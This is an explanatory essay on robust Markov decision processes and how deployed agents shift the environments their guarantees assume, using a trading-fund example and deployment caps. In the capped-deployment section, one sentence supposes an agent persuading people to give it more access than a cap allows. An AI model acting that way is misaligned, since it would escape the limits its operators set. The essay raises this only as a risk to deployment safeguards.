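An ordinary Markov decision process has one transition kernel. A *robust Markov decision process* has an uncertainty set 𝒫 of kernels, any of which may turn out to be the true one. Satia and Lave wrote the first paper on the idea in 1973, according to Grand-Clément (2026) in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*. If V(π, P) is the total reward that policy π can expect under kernel P, with later rewards discounted, the policy's worst-case value is

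W(π) = min over P in 𝒫 of V(π, P)

This value is the robustness guarantee, and a robust policy is one that makes it as high as possible.

Suppose the fund's trading program offers shares for sale at a stated price, and buyers accepted 90 per cent of such offers in the past. The fund earns 20 cents a share when an offer is accepted. If nobody accepts, the fund has to sell later for less and loses 80 cents a share. At a 90 per cent acceptance rate, the program earns an average of 10 cents a share. If the engineers allow for any rate from 85 to 95 per cent, they can guarantee an average of at least 5 cents a share, which is what the program earns in the worst case of 85 per cent.

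Engineers usually build the set around an estimate from past data and include every kernel within a radius ρ of it. One measure of distance, L1, adds up the absolute differences in the probability of each next state. When the acceptance rate falls from 90 to 85 per cent, the refusal rate rises from 10 to 15 per cent, so the L1 distance is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1, which is the radius of the fund's set. The largest possible distance is 2, between kernels with no outcome in common.

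An uncertainty set often comes with a confidence level. If the data make it 95 per cent likely that the set contains the true transition kernel, the robust policy achieves its guaranteed value with a probability of at least 95 per cent. But the true kernel here is the one that produced the data, so the guarantee covers errors in estimating that kernel, not changes caused by the agent's release. More data can even leave less room for those changes, because a hundred times as many records typically cut the estimation error to a tenth, and engineers may then shrink the set to match.

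### Rectangular sets

Suppose the acceptance rates on quiet and busy days can each lie anywhere from 85 to 95 per cent, independently of each other. A graph of the possible pairs is a filled square, and researchers call a set like this *rectangular*. A set is *s-rectangular* if the transition probabilities in each state can vary independently of those in other states. It is *sa-rectangular* if they can also vary independently for each action. If the engineers know that the two rates are always equal, only the diagonal of the square remains, and the set is not rectangular.

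Linking the rates makes the set smaller, which can raise the guarantee, but the set may no longer be rectangular. With a rectangular set, a computer can search for the worst kernel one state at a time. Grand-Clément shows that without rectangularity, even calculating the worst-case value of a single policy can be NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large problem.

### An environment that reacts

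Suppose deploying policy π changes the kernel to P_π. If P_π is still in the set, the policy earns at least W(π), because W(π) is the policy's lowest value across all kernels in the set. The engineers don't need to know why the kernel changed. If other traders respond to the program and the acceptance rate drops to 86 per cent, the program earns 6 cents a share, which is more than the guaranteed 5. If the rate drops to 75 per cent, the kernel is outside the set and the program loses 5 cents a share.

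Other traders may also keep adjusting instead of reacting once. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in a survey also called *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, distinguish *static* uncertainty, where one unknown kernel applies throughout, from *dynamic* uncertainty, where the kernel can change at every step. Grand-Clément proves that if the set is rectangular, a policy that depends only on the current state has the same worst-case performance under both, even if the changing kernel can depend on everything that has happened so far. In each state, some transition probabilities are the worst for this policy whatever happened earlier, so changing the kernel can't do more harm than using those probabilities every time.

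With linked states, a kernel that changes over time can reduce an agent's return much more than a fixed one. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, there are two states, and the agent earns 1 when it stays in the same state and nothing when it moves. Whatever the current state, the kernel sends the agent to the first state with probability λ and to the second with probability 1 − λ. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent earns about 5 out of a possible 10 under the worst fixed λ. If λ alternates between 0 and 1, the agent moves every time and earns nothing, although every kernel it faces is in the set.

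Agents that learn from experience are also vulnerable. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two doors, one of which gives a reward of 1 and the other nothing, and the set allows either door to be the good one. If the good door never changes, the agent can choose at random once and use the result to choose correctly from then on. With one choice rewarded every second step and a discount factor of 0.9, this earns 4.29 on average. But an environment that swaps the doors in response to the agent's choices can reduce this to 0.45. Choosing at random every time earns 2.37 in both cases. Engineers who certify a learning agent should therefore assume that its environment can change in response to what the agent does.

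### How large a share a set can cover

The following calculation gives the largest deployment share at which the kernel stays in the set. It is an illustration, not an estimate for any real market.

1. Let P₀ be the original kernel and P₁ the kernel if the agent handled every decision. With a share of α, suppose the kernel is the mixture (1 − α)P₀ + αP₁.
2. If P₀ and P₁ are a distance D apart, the mixture is a distance αD from P₀.
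3. A set of radius ρ around P₀ therefore covers the mixture as long as αD ≤ ρ, so the largest share it covers is ρ/D.

Suppose buyers would accept only 50 per cent of offers if the program made all of them. D is then 0.8, and a set with a radius of 0.1 covers shares up to 12.5 per cent. At that share the acceptance rate is 85 per cent, the edge of the set. Now suppose buyers would accept only 10 per cent if a stronger version of the program made all the offers, perhaps because its offers give other traders more reason to wait. D doubles to 1.6, and the largest share the set covers halves to 6.25 per cent.

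In a mixture, the shift is proportional to the agent's share, as in Hardt and colleagues' model economy. In Cournot's market, a small firm's effect shrinks roughly with the square of its share, while the price impact of large orders grows with the square root of order size. The table gives the limit for each pattern, assuming the same shift at full deployment.

| How the shift grows | Limit if D = 0.8 | Limit if D = 1.6 |
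|---|---|---|
| With the square of the share | 35% | 25% |
| In proportion to the share | 12.5% | 6.25% |
| With the square root of the share | 1.6% | 0.4% |

The pattern affects the limit more than doubling D does. If the pattern is a square root, the limit is (ρ/D)², so a program with 2 per cent of the market would be outside the set.

The limit is lower in practice for two reasons. First, if the estimate of the original kernel may be wrong by 0.04, only 0.06 of the radius remains for the reaction, and the proportional limit falls from 12.5 to 7.5 per cent. Second, the share varies from state to state. A program that handles 5 per cent of trades on an average day may handle 40 per cent in a panic, when other traders withdraw, and the kernel for that state would be well outside the set.

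### Beyond the edge of the set

When the kernel leaves the set, the guarantee weakens gradually. At a share of 20 per cent, the mixture with D = 0.8 is 0.16 from the original kernel, which is 0.06 beyond the edge. The original guarantee still holds for the nearest kernel in the set. A standard result called the *simulation lemma* then limits how much worse the policy can do under the actual kernel. If each reward is between 0 and 1, later rewards have a discount of γ, and the kernels are a distance ε apart, the values differ by at most

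γε / (2(1 − γ)²)

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.06, this is 2.7, while the highest possible value is 10.

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives the smallest limit that always holds. For the same numbers, it is 2.13. The worst case is an agent that used to earn 1 at every step and now has a 3 per cent chance at each step of falling into a state where it earns nothing for ever. The table applies both limits to a program with an original guarantee of 6.

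| Share | Distance beyond the set | Loss by the older limit | Loss by Lobel and Parr's limit | Remaining guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.06 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| 50% | 0.3 | More than 10 | 5.7 | 0.3 |
| 100% | 0.7 | More than 10 | 7.6 | None |

These figures are upper bounds on the loss, so the actual loss may be much smaller. They cover only changes in the transition kernel, so a reaction that also changed the rewards could cause a larger loss.

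The loss grows quickly for agents that plan further ahead. With γ = 0.99, the highest possible value is 100, and the same distance of 0.06 can reduce it by up to 75. A small overshoot can therefore lose this agent up to three quarters of the maximum, compared with at most about a fifth for the first agent. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that further progress has to come from training better simulators, not from better mathematics about their errors, because Lobel and Parr's limit is exact.

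### When to certify an agent again

A robustness guarantee applies to only one policy, so engineers have to recalculate the worst-case value after any upgrade that changes the policy, even if the environment stays the same. They can do this with the old uncertainty set. Checking whether that set still contains the actual transition kernel is harder because it requires new measurements of the environment. Engineers would need those measurements after capability upgrades if the agent's effect on its environment grows with capability, or after wider deployment if it grows with deployment.

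If an agent's effect grows with its capability, engineers should measure again after each major upgrade, even if the agent has few users. If the effect grows only with deployment, an upgrade does not change D, so they need to measure again only when the agent's share, permissions or integration grow. If the effect depends on the product of capability and deployment, a change in either can move the kernel outside the set, so engineers have to consider the two together.

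For example, a program with a 5 per cent share and D = 0.8 shifts the kernel by 0.04. One team tests an upgrade that doubles D at the current share and finds a shift of 0.08. Another team plans to double the share to 10 per cent with the current model and also finds a shift of 0.08. Both results are inside the radius of 0.1, so both teams go ahead, but the two changes together shift the kernel by 0.16, which is outside the radius.

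Since D cannot exceed 2, the mixture also implies that a set with a radius of 0.1 covers any share up to 5 per cent, however skilled the agent. But the mixture assumes that the agent has no effect on decisions it does not handle. A defender of the capability claim would reject that assumption, so the result is not evidence against the claim. If thousands of traders copy a skilled program, or a website changes its rules for everyone because of what some agents do, the kernel also changes for decisions the agent did not handle. An engineer who relies on the 5 per cent figure has to check that nothing of this kind is happening.

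Replacing one model with another of similar ability is a further reason to measure again, as Lee's pricing experiment suggested.

### Why the share must include copies

The kernel depends on what everyone in the market does. Suppose ten funds run the same program, each with 2 per cent of the market. Each fund's engineers calculate a shift of 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.016, far inside the set. But the ten programs together shift the kernel by 0.16, which is outside the set, so none of the ten guarantees applies, even though every fund did its calculation correctly. The α in the formula therefore has to be the combined share. It should also include, at least in part, the share of different models that tend to make the same choices.

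The original kernel already includes the effect of copies that were running when the fund collected its data, so only growth since then counts towards the shift. If copies had 8 per cent of the market during that period and now have 20 per cent, the shift is 0.12 × 0.8 = 0.096, which is just inside the set.

A fund usually can't calculate the combined share because it doesn't know which programs its rivals use. The model's developer can count its direct customers but not people who run downloaded copies. A regulator could ask every fund which program it uses. Both the developer and the regulator are therefore better placed than a single fund to decide when the kernel needs to be measured again.

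### Comparing the remedies

Engineers who expect a reaction outside the set can deal with it in several ways, which differ mainly in how much knowledge of the reaction they require in advance.

| Remedy | What engineers need to know | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A wider set | The largest likely reaction | A lower guarantee and a more timid agent |
| A model of the reaction | How the reaction depends on the policy | Experiments, and losses if the model is wrong |
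| A set that depends on the decision | A range of likely reactions to each policy | More data and harder computation |
| Capped or staged deployment | The combined share, and an upper limit on D | Delay and lost business |

### Wider sets

The fund could cover a share of 20 per cent when D is 0.8 by widening its set from a radius of 0.1 to 0.16. The worst acceptance rate is then 82 per cent, and the guarantee falls from 5 cents to 2. The guarantee reaches zero at a radius of 0.2. If the radius is any larger, the robust policy is to make no offers, even if the reaction would have left a profit.

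In *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026) tested how performance depends on the radius in simulated robots. They made trained agents plan for bad outcomes without retraining them, then changed the robots' bodies, for instance by making a hopping robot's torso heavier. For that robot, increasing the radius improved performance at first and made little difference between 0.045 and 0.075, but performance declined at 0.12. Because a robot's torso doesn't respond to the agent's policy, the test shows how caution affects performance but not whether it protects against an environment that reacts to the agent. The method has no formal guarantee.

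How engineers measure the distance between kernels can matter as much as the radius. Many sets use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares how likely each outcome is under two kernels. However large the radius, a common version of these sets excludes any kernel that allows an outcome the original kernel treats as impossible, so it would leave out some of the most important reactions. For example, arXiv's records from before it limited submissions contain no case of the server refusing a third paper because of a monthly cap. Sets based on *optimal transport*, which measures how far probability has to move from one outcome to another, can include new outcomes.

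Another option is to widen the set only in the direction engineers expect the reaction to take. *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) builds sets by mixing a few chosen kernels and limiting the weight of each. A fund could mix its original kernel with the one it expects under full deployment, and give the second a weight of at most 20 per cent. In a market with many possible outcomes, this leaves out most of the kernels in a ball of radius 0.16, so the guarantee can be higher. The method needs only samples from the chosen kernels, though ten times the accuracy takes about a hundred times as many samples. A simulator can supply them for a robot arm with uncertain friction, but nobody can sample a market's response to full deployment before it happens, so the fund would have to guess that kernel.

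### Modelling the reaction

A fund that knew the response could plan for it instead of insuring against it. With D = 0.8, the acceptance rate is 90 per cent minus 0.4 points for each percentage point of the program's share. Profit per share falls from 10 cents to zero as the program's share rises to 25 per cent, and total profit is highest at 12.5 per cent. At 20 per cent the fund would sell more but earn less, so it would have no reason to expand that far.

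The model may be wrong. If an upgrade has doubled D without the fund noticing, the acceptance rate at 12.5 per cent is 80 and the profit is zero. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) classifies problems of this kind by how much information the designer has about the response. If the fund has never deployed the program, its records contain no such information.

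The fund could learn the response through trial deployments, as Chen and Huang's algorithm does. But their proof assumes that the kernel changes smoothly with the policy and that the agent visits every state often enough. The smoothness assumption fails in a market where traders ignore a program until it becomes conspicuous and then all react at once.

Mandal's method handles sudden reactions but gives a weaker guarantee. If the kernel's range across policies is 0.01 and the discount factor is 0.9, the method's upper bound on the remaining instability is 9 before constant factors, a hundred times the figure in his impossibility result. The highest possible value is 10, so the guarantee means little for such an agent unless the constant is very small.

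A stability guarantee also differs from a robustness guarantee, because a stable policy may still lose money in the environment it creates. An engineer who needs a minimum level of performance still has to calculate a worst case.

### Sets that depend on the decision

A fixed set treats every policy as though it could provoke the same reactions. Suppose other traders respond when the program offers shares in large blocks, and the acceptance rate ends up between 80 and 84 per cent. When it offers them in small lots, few traders notice and the rate stays between 86 and 90 per cent. A fixed set has to cover the whole range from 80 to 90 per cent, so both policies have a guarantee of zero. With a separate set for each policy, the small-lot policy has a guarantee of 6 cents. Unlike a fixed set, separate sets give the engineers a reason to choose a policy for its small effect on other traders.

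Wang, Wang and Johansson (2026), in *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation*, apply this idea to predictive models. After each release, they centre the set on the new data the model has produced, with a radius that can also depend on the model. They then retrain for the worst case in the set and repeat. They prove that this process settles on a stable model if the data respond smoothly enough, and they test it on a simulated credit-scoring problem. Because the new data already include the reaction to the model, the radius only has to cover sampling error and other changes. But no such data exist before the first release, so that release needs another kind of protection.

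*A Markov Decision Process Framework for Enhancing Power System Resilience during Wildfires* (2026) uses sets of failure probabilities that depend on the action. When a grid operator switches off a power line, electricity flows through other lines and changes their risk of failure. The framework therefore gives each action its own list of possible failure probabilities and plans for the worst mixture of them. Engineers can draw up these lists because they understand how electricity flows. But to cover a footprint, the set would also have to change with the operator's policy, for instance if customers who expected frequent cuts bought their own generators.

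In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) go further by letting the agent learn which sets are right. Each decision has a set of possible outcome probabilities, and a decision can be a whole policy for one episode. The actual probabilities can vary in any way within that set, including in response to the agent's past behaviour. One of their examples is an AI system that manages a share portfolio while other traders learn from its behaviour and try to profit at its expense.

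The agent starts with a list of candidate models, at least one of which must be true. Appel and Kosoy compare what the agent earns with the most it could have guaranteed if it had known a true model from the start. In problems with a limited number of states and actions, the average shortfall per episode is at most proportional to one over the square root of the number of episodes, so quadrupling the number of episodes halves this limit. This is close to what an engineer would want for an agent that affects its environment. But the algorithm is not computationally efficient, and the shortfall can be large in the early episodes, when a real fund might run out of money.

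### Capped and staged deployment

The simplest remedy is to keep the agent small. In the illustration, a cap of 12.5 per cent keeps the kernel in the set if D is 0.8, and a cap of 5 per cent does so for any D. The fund can apply the stricter cap without knowing the reaction, but it gives up business that may well have been safe. A cap also works only if the operators can enforce it, which is less certain for an agent that can persuade people to give it more access.

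Staged deployment raises the cap as evidence comes in. The fund could start at 2 per cent, measure the shift, estimate D and then choose the next step. It could also centre a new set on the latest data at each stage. If the radius stays at 0.1 and D at 0.8, each stage can add up to 12.5 percentage points, so reaching the whole market would take at least eight stages. The guarantee may still fall at each stage, because the market is becoming less profitable.

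Small stages of deployment are safe, but their effects are hard to measure. At a share of 2 per cent, the acceptance rate falls only from 90 to 89.2 per cent. For that difference to be twice its standard error, the fund would need about 12,000 offers with the program in the market and as many without it. At a share of 10 per cent, the rate falls to 86 per cent, and about 500 offers with the program and 500 without it are enough. Because acceptance rates change for many other reasons, the fund would also have to compare similar markets at the same time, ideally assigning them different shares at random, as in a saturation design.

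A measurement at one deployment share may not predict the shift at a larger one. A shift of 0.016 at 2 per cent suggests a limit of 12.5 per cent if the shift is proportional to the share. If it grows with the square of the share, the kernel leaves the set at only 5 per cent. Effects can grow faster than the share, as in Germany's two-station petrol markets, where margins did not rise until both stations had adopted pricing software. If the shift grows more slowly than the share, for example with its square root, the proportional estimate is too cautious. Measuring at two or more shares helps distinguish these patterns but cannot rule out a sudden change at a higher share.

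Each stage also has to last long enough for people to notice the agent and adapt. Withdrawing the agent afterwards may not restore the old kernel, because a trader who has learned to wait for lower prices may keep waiting, and a website may keep a rule after the programs that prompted it are gone.

One fund expanding in stages does not limit its rivals. If ten funds with the same program each go from 1 to 2 per cent in the same month, their combined share rises from 10 to 20 per cent, though each fund's step looks small. The developer could prevent this by releasing an upgrade to a few funds at a time, which would also leave the others as a comparison group.
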